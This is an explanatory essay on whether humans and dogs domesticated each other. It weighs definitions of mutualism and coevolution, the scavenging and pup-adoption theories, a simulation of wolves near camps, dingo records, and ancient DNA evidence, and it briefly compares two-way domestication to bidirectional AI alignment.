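# Did humans and dogs domesticate each other? The evidence for two-way adaptation and its bearing on AI alignment

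## What it means to call domestication a mutualism

Domestication is the process by which wild plants, animals and microbes become the crops, livestock, pets and microbial cultures that live alongside people. Dogs, which descend from wolves, are the oldest domestic animals. Domestic relationships appear in the archaeological record only within about the last 20,000 years, a small fraction of the time our species has existed, but they have had disproportionately large effects. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) point out in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that farms and rangeland now cover a third of the planet's unfrozen land, and that people, livestock and pets make up 94 per cent of the mass of all living mammals.

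One account of domestication treats it as a relationship in which both species benefited and both changed, whereas most people think of it as something humans did to other species. Dogs are the leading example. On this view, wolves and people each did better in the other's company and evolved in response. Whether this is true depends partly on evidence from bones, genes and behaviour, and partly on how the terms are defined, which researchers don't agree on. Charles Reed, introducing a 1978 volume on the origins of agriculture, wrote that he had got lost in a "semantic bog" over the term "domestication". *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) starts from that remark and then examines the published definitions clause by clause. Lord and colleagues counted 38 definitions for 13 derived terms, such as "self-domestication" and "semi-domestication".

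### Mastery and mutual benefit

Penn State's teaching page *The Nature and Timing of Agricultural Domestication* quotes two definitions that plainly present domestication as human mastery. The archaeologist Bruce Smith defined it in 1995 as "the human creation of a new form of plant or animal". In 2002, the geographer Jared Diamond described a domesticate as a species that people breed in captivity and so alter to suit their own needs. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon had similarly credited wheat to human research and intelligence rather than to nature.

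Darwin's position was more mixed. He gave great weight to what he called unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they value and kill the others without intending to alter the breed. Spengler and colleagues argue that the early Darwinians mostly followed him, that anthropologists in the second half of the twentieth century revived the idea that domestication was a deliberate invention, and that this idea began to lose support again around 2009. Lord and colleagues still partly blame Darwin, because his comparison between breeders and nature, though a good way to explain selection, made "artificial" and "natural" selection look like two different processes.

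Several facts are hard to reconcile with the idea of domestication as human mastery. Between 76 and 83 per cent of the world's dogs live outside direct human control. Chickens are now kept mostly for food, but their domestication began when dry rice farming drew wild junglefowl towards people, and they did not become part of the human diet until more than 500 years later. Measurements of ancient grain suggest that large grains resulted from competition between seedlings in crowded fields, rather than from farmers selecting for yield. Lord and colleagues use these cases to warn against inferring how a species' domestication began from how people use it today.

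The view of domestication as a mutualism owes most to David Rindos, who wrote in his 1984 book on the origins of agriculture that one could equally well say the plants had chosen humans to protect and spread them. He was using "chosen" figuratively, to mean that a variant that does well around people will spread, partly through human effort, whether or not anyone intends it.

A relationship between two species can arise without planning and benefit only one of them. When people in the Near East began to live in more permanent settlements, at the start of the Natufian period, house mice displaced a rival species around their dwellings, and when people became more mobile again, the rival came back. The settlers didn't plan this, and nobody supposes that the mice made them better off.

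### Gains and losses

Biologists classify relationships between species by their effect on each species' fitness, meaning the average number of surviving descendants its members leave. In a mutualism, each species leaves more descendants because of the other. In commensalism, one species gains and the other is unaffected. In parasitism, one species gains at the other's expense.

| Relationship | Animals' reproduction | People's reproduction | What it would mean for the first dogs |
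|---|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | + | + | Wolves near camps raised more pups, and the people there raised more children |
| Commensalism | + | 0 | Wolves raised more pups on human leftovers, and human families fared the same as before |
| Parasitism by the animals | + | − | Wolves raised more pups, and people lost food or health to them |
| Parasitism by people | − | + | People gained meat, fur or work, and the animals left fewer descendants than they would have in the wild |

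In the supplement to *Evolving around humans*, Lord, Larson and colleagues list two further pairings, one in which both sides lose and one in which one side loses and the other is unaffected. They add that to identify the relationship, a researcher has to measure its effect on the fitness of both populations, a condition that much writing about dogs ignores.

The words "because of" hide a comparison. For dogs it is

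gain to dogs = (descendants left when living with people) − (descendants the same animals would have left without people),

and the gain to people has the same form. A mutualism needs both quantities to be above zero. The trouble lies in the second term, which nobody can observe. A living wolf is a poor stand-in for the wolves that became dogs, since a surviving wild population has been evolving away from the common ancestor for just as long as the domestic one has.

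The comparison also has to count all the relationship's effects. Farming gave people more carbohydrate, and with it worse teeth and vitamin and mineral deficiencies. Measles most likely began when the rinderpest virus passed from cattle to humans, and before vaccines it infected nearly every child. So the food a herd supplies is not enough to justify a plus sign for its owners in the table. The same applies to a dog's help in the hunt if the dog also eats meat and brings disease into the camp.

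Whether two species benefit each other can also depend on where they live. The Scientist's *Insights for Conservation* describes fieldwork on a moth and a flower whose relationship was mutually beneficial in some places and antagonistic in others. The relationship between dogs and people could likewise differ between an Arctic camp and the edge of a modern city.

Fitness is also a narrow measure that doesn't capture welfare. Chickens are extremely numerous, so they count as successful by this measure, regardless of what life in a broiler shed is like. A person may love a dog and still have the same number of children as a neighbour who doesn't keep one. Calling a relationship a mutualism is a claim about descendants, and it leaves open whether either party is happy, free or well treated.

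### Strict coevolution and parallel evolution

The claim that both sides changed needs the same care as the claim that both sides gained. The usual reference point is the definition of coevolution that the ecologist Daniel Janzen proposed in 1980, which Yoder (2025) quotes and analyzes in *Don't ask "when is it coevolution?" — ask "how?"*. Under this definition, a trait in one population evolves in response to a trait in a second population, and the second population then evolves in response to that change in the first. For dogs, the first step might be wolves growing less fearful, over generations, around people who tolerated them. The second would be some heritable change in people that the tamer wolves brought about; without it, dogs have adapted to people, but the adaptation is one-way.

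Later writers tightened the definition, and most biologists now use a strict sense in which coevolution is specific (it concerns two particular species), reciprocal (each adapts to the other), and simultaneous. Janzen did not require simultaneity, as Yoder shows. Strict coevolution is very hard to document in the wild, because a researcher has to establish how a trait affects reproduction in one species, do the same in the other, and trace both effects to the interaction between them. Nobody has done this in full for yuccas and the moths that pollinate them, for shellfish and their predators, or for fruit-eating animals and the plants whose seeds they carry, though all three are textbook examples. For milkweeds and monarch butterflies, researchers measured selection on the plant's poisons in 2005 but did not measure selection on the butterfly's ability to detoxify and store them until 2021.

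Coevolution is easier to observe in the laboratory, where experimenters have watched bacteria and the viruses that infect them adapt to each other over many short generations. Humans are much harder to study. At 25 years to a generation, 20,000 years is only 800 generations, and Lord and colleagues call selection over such a span extremely difficult to detect in so long-lived a species. If dogs and people fail to meet the strict standard, that is weak evidence against their coevolution, since pairs that nearly every biologist believes coevolved have failed it too. But a claim of two-way evolution still needs some positive evidence that humans evolved in response to dogs.

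Yoder proposes loosening the definition. Evolution might count as shared even if the partners change in turn, whole groups of species are involved, or some of the changes are due to chance rather than adaptation. Yoder still requires reciprocity, meaning that each side must cause evolutionary change in the other. Cats probably don't qualify, because although they have plainly adapted to living with people, Yoder thinks it unlikely that they have altered the evolution of human populations.

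Reciprocity also separates coevolution from parallel evolution, in which two species undergo similar heritable changes because they share an environment. If herders and their dogs moved to a high plateau, for example, both might evolve over many generations to cope with thin air, but neither would have changed because of the other. Parallel evolution could also explain why some genes show recent selection in both dogs and humans, so such genes are not enough to establish coevolution.

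People can also change without genetic change, by learning to herd, hunt with dogs or sleep beside them. Sometimes a learned practice then drives genetic change, which biologists call gene–culture coevolution. Dairying, for example, probably drove the evolution of the ability to digest milk in adulthood. Some researchers, however, use "coevolution" for relationships in which humans changed only their habits. Lord and colleagues suggest the awkward but more accurate term "codevelopment" for these.

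Coevolution and mutualism can each occur without the other. *Uncovering Cryptic Coevolution* (Nuismer, Week and Harmon, 2022) includes toxic newts and the garter snakes that eat them among its textbook examples of coevolution, although their relationship is not a mutualism. Yoder notes that a bee may pollinate a clover effectively today even if the two have not shaped each other's evolution. Dogs and people could therefore be mutualists that never coevolved, or they could have coevolved in a relationship that harmed one side.

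### Three definitions of domestication

The archaeologist Melinda Zeder includes both ideas in her definition of domestication as a "coevolutionary mutualism between domesticator and domesticate" (*Core questions in domestication research*, 2015). She distinguishes domestication from management and agriculture, which are things people do. Her well-known scheme of three pathways into domestication is separate from this definition and describes how the process starts. Lord and colleagues list the 2015 paper among those in which the human half of the coevolution may be purely cultural.

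Purugganan (2022), in *What is domestication?*, also starts from a coevolutionary process and a mutualism, but adds that one species controls the fitness of another to gain resources or services from it. Alam and Purugganan (2024), in *Domestication and the evolution of crops*, specify that this means control over reproduction or propagation. One merit of the definition is that it also covers non-human domesticators, such as ants that farm fungi and fish that keep algae. The definition leads Purugganan to doubt that humans are domesticated, because no other species controlled human fitness while human traits evolved. The ethnobotanist Charles Clement objected that control is not a necessary part of domestication, and Purugganan replied that the definition was meant to identify one specific type of mutualism.

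Lord and colleagues define domestication as the evolution of a nonhuman population in response to a niche that human activity creates. Their definition does not require benefit, control or any change in humans. They call a population domestic once it can no longer sustain itself outside that niche. By this standard, horses are not domestic, because herds of them sustain themselves without people. The common bed bug probably is domestic, although it is a parasite. Dogs are domestic, but Australia's dingoes, which descend from domestic dogs, no longer are.

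| Definition | Must people gain? | Must people change? | Must one side control the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeder | Yes | Yes, though perhaps only in culture | Not part of the definition |
| Purugganan | Yes, as the controlling species | Yes, as part of a coevolutionary process | Yes |
| Lord and colleagues | No | No | No |

The claim that humans and dogs domesticated each other fares differently under four definitions of domestication, though the history of wolves and people is the same under each. On Zeder's definition, calling dogs domestic already implies that people gained from them, without any evidence from bones. On Purugganan's, the claim is false unless dogs somehow controlled human reproduction, and the millions of street and village dogs that breed freely are hard to classify. Lord and colleagues apply the word only to nonhuman populations, so for them the claim is false whatever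 dogs may have done to human genes or survival. Spengler and colleagues count any heritable change in a population's traits that results from interactions with humans, and accept that the term then covers birds at a feeder and "even yourself". On that definition, the human half of the claim is almost automatically true.

Spengler and colleagues object to any definition that requires human benefit, because it makes an animal's status depend on human opinion. Under such a definition, rats might become domestic if more people kept them as pets. Rye and oats, which probably began as weeds in other crops, would count as undomesticated until people found a use for them. The worry about very broad definitions is that they cover too much to distinguish domestication from anything else. In *Exploring the Semantic Bog of Definitions of Domestication*, Clement criticises the recent extension of the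 term to all human dealings with other species, and argues that universal definitions hide human agency and the different ways societies live with plants and animals.

The definition from Lord and colleagues has an odd implication for horses, but it is useful for testing whether dogs and people are a mutualism because it assumes nothing about the human side. "Domestication" can then refer to what happened to the dogs. Whether people benefited, whether they changed and who was in control remain questions to test against evidence.

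### Four questions for the evidence

Once the word no longer carries the argument, the claim of mutual domestication comes apart into four questions. They can have different answers.

1. Did the animals gain? The test is whether wolves that took up with people, and the dogs that came from them, left more descendants than they would have otherwise. The huge number of dogs alive today bears on this, but it says more about the present than about the first few thousand years.

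2. Did people gain? Here the evidence would have to show that people with dogs left more descendants than similar people without them. Signs that people valued dogs, fed them or buried them with care fall short of that, though they are worth having.

3. Did each side change heritably because of the other? Dogs obviously differ from wolves. The doubt is on the human side, where a researcher has to rule out both learned habits and parallel evolution.

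4. Who set the terms? One party may decide what the other eats, where it lives, whether it breeds and when it dies, and both may still leave more descendants than they would apart. Fungi in an ants' nest are in roughly that position. A plus sign on each side is compatible with almost any distribution of power.

The same questions apply to AI alignment, which means making AI systems act as the people they serve intend and in those people's interests. Alignment is usually understood as a one-way process in which developers alter the system until it suits people, much as a breeder alters a dog in the mastery picture. Two-way alignment, or bidirectional alignment, is the view that alignment also includes people and institutions adapting to AI. If dogs and humans shaped each other to the benefit of both, their history looks like an encouraging precedent for that view. But an AI system does not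 leave descendants as a wolf does, so its "gain" must be measured differently, and people who adapt to AI within a few years are changing their habits, not their genes. The question of who sets the terms applies to AI without any such adjustment.

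## Scavenging or adopted pups: theories and simulations of how wolves became dogs

Dogs became domestic before any other animal and before farming, so hunter-gatherers had no earlier example to follow and no reason to expect a domestic animal. Researchers therefore look for a process that could have started by accident. Zeder proposed in 2012 that animals have followed three pathways into domestication, and *The Evolution of Animal Domestication* (Larson and Fuller, 2014) sorts 32 species among them.

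On the commensal pathway, wild animals come to feed on human waste, or on the mice and other small creatures that live off human stores, and the tamer individuals do best. Cats and guinea pigs became domestic this way. On the prey pathway, hunters who are running short of game begin to manage the herds. By about 10,000 years ago, people in the Fertile Crescent were killing the young males of several species and sparing the females to breed, which led to domestic sheep, goats and cattle. The directed pathway is the only one on which people set out to domesticate a species, an idea they get from already keeping others. Horses, donkeys and pet hamsters are examples. All pet hamsters descend from a single pair of siblings taken from the Syrian desert in 1930.

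Larson and Fuller treat dogs as the archetypal case of the commensal pathway. The pathway is named only for its first stage, which is followed by habituation, partnership and finally captivity, in which people control the animals' breeding. Not everyone agrees that dogs followed this pathway. In the main rival account, people started the process by taking wolf pups from their dens and raising them.

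### The scavenging account

In the scavenging account, hunter-gatherers leave carcasses and other food waste around their camps, and some wolves come to eat it. Wolves differ in how close they let a person come before they run. The bolder ones get more of the food and raise more pups, and if boldness is partly inherited, the next generation near the camps is a little bolder. These wolves begin to breed mostly with one another and diverge from other wolves. People notice only after this that the animals warn of strangers or track game well, and start to feed and protect the most useful ones.

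The ethologist Konrad Lorenz told a version of this story in *Man Meets Dog* (1953), though he believed that most dogs descend from jackals. Present-day versions owe more to *Dogs* (2001), by the biologists Raymond and Lorna Coppinger, and to observations of dogs that live off rubbish dumps in Africa and Latin America. The Coppingers described the village as a new niche for wolves genetically disposed to flee later than others. People only had to live there and throw things away, so in this account the relationship began as commensalism.

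The separation from other wolves is the hardest part to explain. Wolves roam widely, and when a tame wolf mates with an ordinary one, the tameness is diluted in their pups. Larson and Fuller point to living wolves that have partly separated without a physical barrier. In North America, one population follows migrating caribou while another holds territories in the northern forest. They share ground for part of the year and interbreed to some extent, yet they differ in genes and colour. An ice-age population could have followed bands of hunters in the same way. The comparison makes a split plausible but doesn't show how long one would take. Some critics of the scavenging account have argued that natural selection alone would have been too slow.

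### A simulation of wolves near camps

*Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection* (Elzinga, Kulwicki and colleagues, 2025) tested that objection with an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which individual animals follow fixed rules. Each simulated canine has an age, a sex and one inherited trait, its tolerance of humans, which runs from 0 (a typical wolf) to 1 (dog-like). The population starts at 500 animals, most of them near 0. Each run lasts 15,000 simulated years, representing the period from roughly 30,000 to 15,000 years ago, before there is strong evidence that people were breeding dogs selectively.

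In the model, each unit of food keeps one animal alive for a year. Some units are wild, and animals can get the rest only by scavenging around people. In one version, the share from people stays at 15 per cent, and in another it rises steadily from zero to 30 per cent.

1. The animals try for human food in an order set by a lottery that favours the tolerant. An animal with tolerance τ succeeds with probability τ.
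2. Those still unfed try for wild food under the same rules, with 1 − τ in place of τ. Any that fail again starve.
3. Some of the survivors die of other causes, at rates that depend on their age.
4. Females aged two or over may breed, though fewer do so when the population is close to the limit of its food. Litters average 6.8 pups, and half the pups survive their first year.
5. Each pup's tolerance falls at random between its parents' values, with a little noise added. One pup in a hundred is a mutant, which can have any value from 0 to 1 with equal chance.

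The female's choice of mate turned out to be the decision that mattered most. In one version of the simulation, she is equally likely to mate with any adult male. In the other, she considers only males whose tolerance is within 0.2 of her own and favours the closest match. Pairs last for one year.

The feeding rules put animals in the middle of the scale at a disadvantage. An animal that gets one try at each kind of food misses both with probability

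(1 − τ) × τ,

which is 0.25 for an animal with a tolerance of 0.5 but only 0.09 for one at 0.1 or 0.9. Specialists of either sort therefore go hungry less often. But random mating keeps refilling the middle, because a tame mother and a wild father mostly have pups that are neither.

Every ten simulated years, the team tested whether the tolerance values formed more than one cluster. They counted a separate tame population only if the clusters stayed distinct for 1,500 years in a row.

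| Choice of mate | Other settings | Runs that produced a separate tame population |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Standard | 0% |
| Similar tolerance | Standard, steady human food | 66.2% |
| Similar tolerance | Standard, rising human food | 82.2% |
| Similar tolerance | Standard, both food versions combined | 74.2% |
| Similar tolerance | Varied over wide ranges | 6.7% |

When the split happened under standard settings, it took a median of 8,030 years. The objection about time therefore fails, but only if wolves tended to mate with wolves of similar tolerance. In the model, random mating produced no lasting tame group even when people supplied half of all the food for the full 15,000 years.

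The evolutionary biologist Bridgett vonHoldt, interviewed for *Maybe dogs didn't need us at all to domesticate themselves* (Brookshire, 2025), thought that tamer wolves would probably mate with each other because they were nearby. The model doesn't include location, so its mating rule can represent proximity as well as preference. Elzinga and colleagues acknowledge that including location could make the split harder, because tameness would not spread easily where there were few people.

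The figure dropped from 74.2 to 6.7 per cent in runs where the team varied all the uncertain quantities at once, including the peak share of food that people supplied, which ranged from 1 to 50 per cent. Splits were rare when food was reliable, mutations were uncommon and people supplied little food. Both percentages depend heavily on values the researchers chose, so neither is the probability that dogs arose by scavenging.

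Some of the simplifications probably make the split too easy. In the model, two wild parents can produce a fully dog-like pup in a single step, whereas real tameness may need many small genetic changes. Using one trait also assumes that selection for tameness brings other dog-like features with it, as it did when Dmitry Belyaev bred farm foxes for tameness and got drooping ears and piebald coats. Each animal also eats only one kind of food for a whole year, so no wolf in the model can get, say, a tenth of its diet from camps.

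The model treats people only as a source of food. It doesn't include people killing bold wolves or feeding favourites, or human births and deaths. So it can't show whether people gained from the wolves, and it doesn't compare scavenging with pup adoption. Elzinga and colleagues say their results neither prove nor disprove the scavenging account. They also found that the amount of human food was among the strongest influences on the outcome, which lends weight to another objection to that account, that Ice Age people left too little food.

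### Too little waste and too much danger

Serpell (2021), in *Commensalism or Cross-Species Adoption?*, makes that objection in detail. Estimates for the coldest part of the last ice age put human density at 2 to 12 people per 100 square kilometres and the population of Europe at fewer than 30,000. A wolf needs about three kilograms of high-protein food a day to reproduce successfully. To support ten wolves on leftovers alone, each person in a band of 30 would have to leave about a kilogram of edible waste every day. Wolves that scavenged only part of the time would need less waste, but they would be under weaker selection for tameness.

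Free-roaming dogs live on waste today, mostly where many people live and rubbish collection is poor. Even there, many pups and adults die, and some populations barely hold steady without owned dogs joining them. Serpell infers that permanent populations of scavenging dogs became possible only with the first large towns, about 8,000 years ago, long after wolves had become dogs.

These figures aren't conclusive, because waste may have been concentrated in a few places. Ice Age people left great heaps of mammoth bones at sites in central and eastern Europe, which may be the remains of hunts that also fed wolves, or building material collected where wood was scarce. Hunters may also have had spare meat in winter. Humans can meet only about a fifth of their energy needs from protein, so a band living on lean game could have had more meat than it could use. Serpell uses this surplus to explain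 how people could have fed pet wolves. But wolves could just as easily have eaten it from a rubbish heap, so the surplus supports both accounts.

Much then depends on what people did with their leftovers. Recent hunter-gatherers are often careful with animal remains. The Koyukon of Alaska, for example, store meat where scavengers cannot defile it, because they believe waste would offend the animal's protective spirit. Nobody knows whether Ice Age hunters had similar rules, and Serpell concedes that recent societies may be poor models for ancient ones.

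Wolves that have lost their fear of people are also dangerous. In Algonquin Park in Canada, four wolves made five attacks on people between 1987 and 2000, and all four had been taking food from campers for weeks or months beforehand. French archives record more than 3,000 fatal wolf attacks between the fifteenth and twentieth centuries, with women and children especially at risk. Serpell thinks hunter-gatherers are highly unlikely to have been comfortable with such animals around their camps. The palaeontologist Mietje Germonpré told Brookshire that people of the period seem to have kept large carnivores away from their camps to protect stored food. If they killed the boldest wolves, selection near camps would have favoured fearful ones.

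Even if scavenging happened, it would explain only how wolves became habituated to people, meaning that they stopped running away. Hunting together, herding and guarding a family depend on socialisation, in which an animal seeks people out because it has formed bonds with them. Wolves form these bonds readily only when they are very young.

### Adopted pups and the dingo comparison

Francis Galton proposed in 1865 that domestication grew out of keeping young wild animals as pets, and Serpell favours this account for dogs. Wolf pups form their first attachments between about one and three weeks of age and are hard to win over by five or six weeks, so people would have had to take them while they were nearly blind and not yet weaned. Women in recent hunter-gatherer societies have breast-fed the pups of wolves and other wild canids, which suggests that people could have raised such young pups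 without bottled milk. In the late eighteenth century, the explorer Samuel Hearne often saw local people in northern North America take wolf pups from the den, play with them and put them back, sometimes after painting the pups' faces red.

Serpell suggests that the habit of nursing wolf pups is a by-product of the human tendency to share childcare, which sometimes extends to the young of other species. The burden would have been small, and people enjoyed it. This explanation doesn't require the pups to have been useful.

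This account also faces serious objections. Hunter-gatherers keep pets in most parts of the world, but domestication began in only a few. Animals also don't inherit the effects of taming. The pups of a hand-raised wolf are born as wild as any others, so people have to socialise each new generation. For a lasting change, people would have to keep the friendlier pups and reject the rest for many generations, and the chosen animals would have to breed mainly with one another. The pup-adoption account, like the scavenging one, therefore has to explain how the tamer line stayed apart from ordinary wolves.

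David Mech and Luc Janssens suggested in 2022 that people kept feeding hand-raised wolves into adulthood. The wolves would then have denned near the camp, paired with each other and kept wild wolves out of their territory. People could then have raised their pups. *The human-initiated model of wolf domestication* (Brumm, Germonpré and Koungoulos, 2023) compares this idea with historical records of Aboriginal Australians and dingoes. Australia is the only place where such records describe mobile foragers routinely taking wild canid pups and raising them as companions.

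Aboriginal people usually took dingo pups at two to four weeks old. The Pitjantjatjara of central Australia killed most of a litter for food and kept a few, often those with unusual markings. Women breast-fed the pups and carried them like babies, and people gave them names and a place in the kinship system. But people largely stopped feeding the pups as they grew, and European visitors to desert camps described emaciated animals living on scraps. At one to two years old, most dingoes seem to have gone back to the wild to breed. Some communities did not allow mature dingoes in camp, and the Yarralin people of northern Australia poisoned those that refused to leave. People got new pups by raiding more dens.

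Mech and Janssens assumed that people kept and fed adult wolves, but the dingo records suggest that foragers often did neither. Brumm and colleagues propose that the wolves bred outside the camp instead. In their account, hand-raised wolves that returned to the wild would have had little fear of people, so many would have denned in a "liminal" zone between the camp and the true wilderness, where they would often have paired with other hand-raised wolves. People looking for pups would have raided the nearest dens, so they would often have raised the offspring of wolves that they or their parents had once picked out. Selection could therefore build up without anyone controlling which animals mated.

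The process would work best where people returned to the same places every spring, when wolves have their pups. Brumm and colleagues point to the large seasonal gatherings at mammoth-hunting sites such as Předmostí, in the Czech Republic, though they do not claim that dogs originated there. Progress would have been slow, because every pup from a more distant den would have brought in genes from wholly wild wolves.

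Australia offers only weak evidence that selection built up. People in the southeast, who were more numerous, moved less and had plenty of fish, buried some dingoes that had lived well past maturity. A few of these had shorter snouts or smaller teeth than wild dingoes, which may have had other causes, but most did not differ. Elsewhere in Australia, a long tradition of raiding dens did not produce a domestic population. Brumm and colleagues suggest that growing human populations in Eurasia exchanged pups with one another and came to depend less on wild dens. This conjecture could explain why the outcome there was different.

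Dingoes are also an imperfect substitute for wolves. Lord and colleagues class them as descendants of domestic dogs, and *The Role of Socialisation in the Taming and Management of Wild Dingoes* (2022) lists descent from early domestic dogs as one possibility. If their ancestors had already undergone some selection for tameness, dingo pups were probably easier to raise than the pups of Ice Age wolves. Still, the records show that mobile foragers could routinely raise wild-living canids, an idea some supporters of the scavenging account had dismissed as a romantic fantasy.

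### How free-ranging dogs mate

Wolves usually breed as a bonded pair, and both parents care for the pups. Free-ranging dogs mostly mate with several partners, and the mother provides most of the care. One explanation is that human breeding, deliberate or not, broke down the wolf system. Car, Adavoudi and colleagues (2025), in *Mating system of free-ranging domestic dogs and its consequences for dog evolution*, examined another explanation, in which an ecological change altered the mating system before human breeding did. In this account, once early dogs lived on predictable human food, pups could survive without a father's help, and males gained less by staying with one female.

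The team reconstructed family trees from the DNA of 526 dogs: 196 from the coast of Morocco, 44 from the outskirts of Rome and 286 from around Chornobyl in Ukraine. Both sexes had offspring with several partners, up to six for a female and seven for a male in the Ukrainian population. In Morocco, 7 of the 24 litters the team could check had more than one father. But mating was not random. In the Moroccan and Italian populations, some pairs produced two to five litters together, often while also breeding with others. The team's simulations of random mating seldom produced so many repeat pairings. Moroccan dogs with stronger social ties also had more offspring.

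This preference for familiar partners may help explain how early dogs stayed separate from wolves, since a female that favours males she knows will seldom mate with a passing wolf. Car and colleagues connect their finding with the simulation result that dogs diverge quickly only when mating is selective. However, the simulated females chose males with a similar tolerance of people, while the real ones seem to choose males they know. The two preferences would have the same effect only if wolves that tolerated people spent their time together, as vonHoldt supposed.

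Evidence from other canids supports the idea that food shapes mating. Dingoes, which hunt wild prey, live mostly in pairs, and wolf packs with access to large prey sometimes contain more than one breeding female. The family trees show that dogs can continue to mate with several partners without human control, but the dogs are modern, and those at Chornobyl descend partly from breeds that people abandoned after the nuclear disaster. It is therefore hard to establish whether this way of mating arose early, as Car and colleagues propose, or long after wolves had become dogs.

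The study doesn't support scavenging over pup adoption either. The dogs in all three populations ate both refuse and food that people gave them. Wolves that people fed by hand around a camp would have had as little need for pair bonds as wolves that raided its rubbish.

### From either beginning to mutual benefit

Alex Capaldi, one of the researchers behind the simulation, told Brookshire that several processes probably contributed and that the question is which was the larger factor. The two accounts are compatible. Wolves that already fed near camps would have had dens that people could easily reach, and pups that people raised there would have formed the bonds with them that scavenging does not explain. Either process could become a mutualism, though neither starts as one.

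| Beginning | Effect on wolves at first | Effect on people at first | What would make it a mutualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scavenging | Those that feed near camps raise more pups | None, or a loss if wolves steal food or attack | People raise more children because the animals warn them of danger or help them hunt |
| Pup adoption | Raided parents lose pups, though adopted pups may survive to breed | A small cost in milk and meat | The same gain for people, and adopted lines that leave more descendants than they would have in the wild |

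In both accounts, people would benefit only later, and a plausible explanation of how domestication began isn't evidence that they did. The adoption account gives more reason to expect a benefit, because socialised animals can work with people. But the scavenging account doesn't rule one out, since an animal that barks at intruders could be useful without being anyone's companion.

Wolves came to people of their own accord in the scavenging account, but that doesn't make it the fairer story, because they didn't agree to domestication on behalf of their descendants. Writers often call the process "self-domestication", but vonHoldt pointed out to Brookshire that it is natural selection. In the simulation, tame animals become common because others starve.

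An unplanned start doesn't guarantee an equal relationship. Larson and Fuller think the prey pathway, which produced livestock, may have been as accidental as the commensal one, since hunters wanted only to keep up the supply of a vanishing resource. Yet people came to control what the animals ate and which of them bred. An unequal relationship can also favour the animals. Zeder, in *Pathways to Animal Domestication* (2012), notes that some writers, including Rindos, have argued that domesticates gained at the expense of human fitness.

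We also can't predict how people will treat animals from the fact that they adopted them deliberately. The Aboriginal women who nursed dingo pups chose to do so, loved the pups and mourned them when they died, but many of the pups were going hungry before they were fully grown.

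## What ancient remains and DNA show about early dogs and their people

Testing an account of how dogs began requires knowing which old bones belonged to dogs, and archaeologists have often got this wrong. They relied mainly on skulls. Dogs usually have shorter muzzles and smaller teeth than wolves, so a short-muzzled skull from an Ice Age camp looked like a dog's. Researchers therefore reported dogs at Goyet in Belgium, Razboinichya Cave in Siberia's Altai Mountains, Předmostí in the Czech Republic and Eliseevichi in western Russia, some of them more than 30,000 years old.

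Later studies contradicted those identifications. In *3D morphometric analysis of fossil canid skulls contradicts the suggested domestication*, Drake, Coquerelle and Colombeau (2015) compared the three-dimensional shapes of skulls from Goyet and Eliseevichi with those of ancient and modern dogs and wolves, and concluded that both animals were wolves. Genomes from all four sites later showed that the animals belonged to wolf populations that have since died out. Researchers also made the opposite mistake in 1919, when those who first described the jaw of a young dog from Bonn-Oberkassel in Germany took it for a wolf's.

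*The emergence and diversification of dog morphology* (Evin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of skull shape so far, covers 643 skulls from the past 50,000 years. The earliest with a distinctly dog-like shape is about 11,000 years old and comes from Veretye in north-western Russia. According to The Jerusalem Post, none of the 17 Ice Age skulls was classified as a dog's. By about 11,000 years ago, dogs' skulls already had roughly half the variety they have today, long before modern breeds existed.

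DNA now puts dogs almost 5,000 years earlier than that. The first dogs may have kept wolf-like skulls for thousands of years. If so, tameness didn't bring the other dog-like features as quickly as it did in Belyaev's foxes. Or the skulls of the first dogs may be missing from the sample, since Ice Age finds are few and mostly fragments. Several of the earliest confirmed dogs are known from jaws or from the bones of newborn pups, which give little evidence of adult skull shape.

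### Genomes, dates and diets

Ancient DNA is broken and incomplete, but a genome has so many positions to compare that even a partial one usually shows whether an animal was a dog or a wolf. Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic*, sampled 27 bones and teeth from six sites between Britain and Iran. They compared the DNA with that of hundreds of dogs and wolves at about 7.5 million positions where canids differ. Of the eight animals with enough DNA for the full comparison, six were dogs and two were wolves. One of the wolves came from the same layer as a dog at Gough's Cave in south-west England, so a canid found at a human site is not necessarily a dog.

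Some older finds had yielded only mitochondrial DNA, which a pup inherits from its mother alone. This DNA placed several suspected Ice Age dogs on a branch of the mitochondrial family tree just outside those of known dogs, so nobody could say whether they were dogs or wolves. The definite dogs from Gough's Cave and from Pınarbaşı in central Türkiye were later found to belong to the same branch. Marsh and colleagues therefore count the animals from Bonn-Oberkassel, Kesslerloch in Switzerland and Grotta Paglicci in Italy as dogs too.

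The evidence for Kesslerloch is now stronger. In *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe*, Bergström, Furtwängler and colleagues (2026) analysed 216 canid remains, 181 of them from Europe before farming. They used a method that raised the share of the animal's own DNA in a sample 10- to 100-fold, and could tell dog from wolf in 141 cases. The Kesslerloch animal was the oldest dog in their data.

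| Site | Approximate age (years) | Earlier identification | What DNA indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyet, Belgium | 34,000 | Dog | Wolf |
| Razboinichya Cave, Altai | 33,000 | Dog | Wolf |
| Předmostí, Czech Republic | 28,500 | Dog | Wolf |
| Eliseevichi, Russia | 17,600 | Dog | Wolf |
| Pınarbaşı, Türkiye | 15,800 | Possible dog | Dog |
| Gough's Cave, England | 14,300 | Possible dog | Dog |
| Bonn-Oberkassel, Germany | 14,300 | Wolf, later dog | Dog (mitochondrial DNA only) |
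| Kesslerloch, Switzerland | 14,200 | Dog | Dog |

Radiocarbon dating can also reveal when bones have moved between layers of soil. At Wezmeh Cave in Iran, the team sampled canids from what looked like an Ice Age deposit, but people had recently disturbed the layer. Dating showed that one wolf lived about 2,700 years ago and one dog about 1,500 years ago.

Isotopes, which are forms of an element with different masses, reveal roughly what an animal ate. Researchers express the proportion of heavy nitrogen in bone as

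δ¹⁵N = (ratio of heavy to light nitrogen in the sample ÷ the same ratio in a standard − 1) × 1,000.

The value rises with each step up the food chain, but it also depends on the local soil and water. To separate the two effects, researchers measure single amino acids. Heavy nitrogen builds up in glutamic acid at every step, while in phenylalanine it hardly changes. An animal's place in the food chain is then

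position = (δ¹⁵N of glutamic acid − δ¹⁵N of phenylalanine − β) ÷ Δ + 1,

where Δ is the amount by which the gap between the two amino acids grows at each step, and β is the size of the gap in the plants or algae at the bottom. Because β differs between land plants and algae, the method can also pick up a diet of fish.

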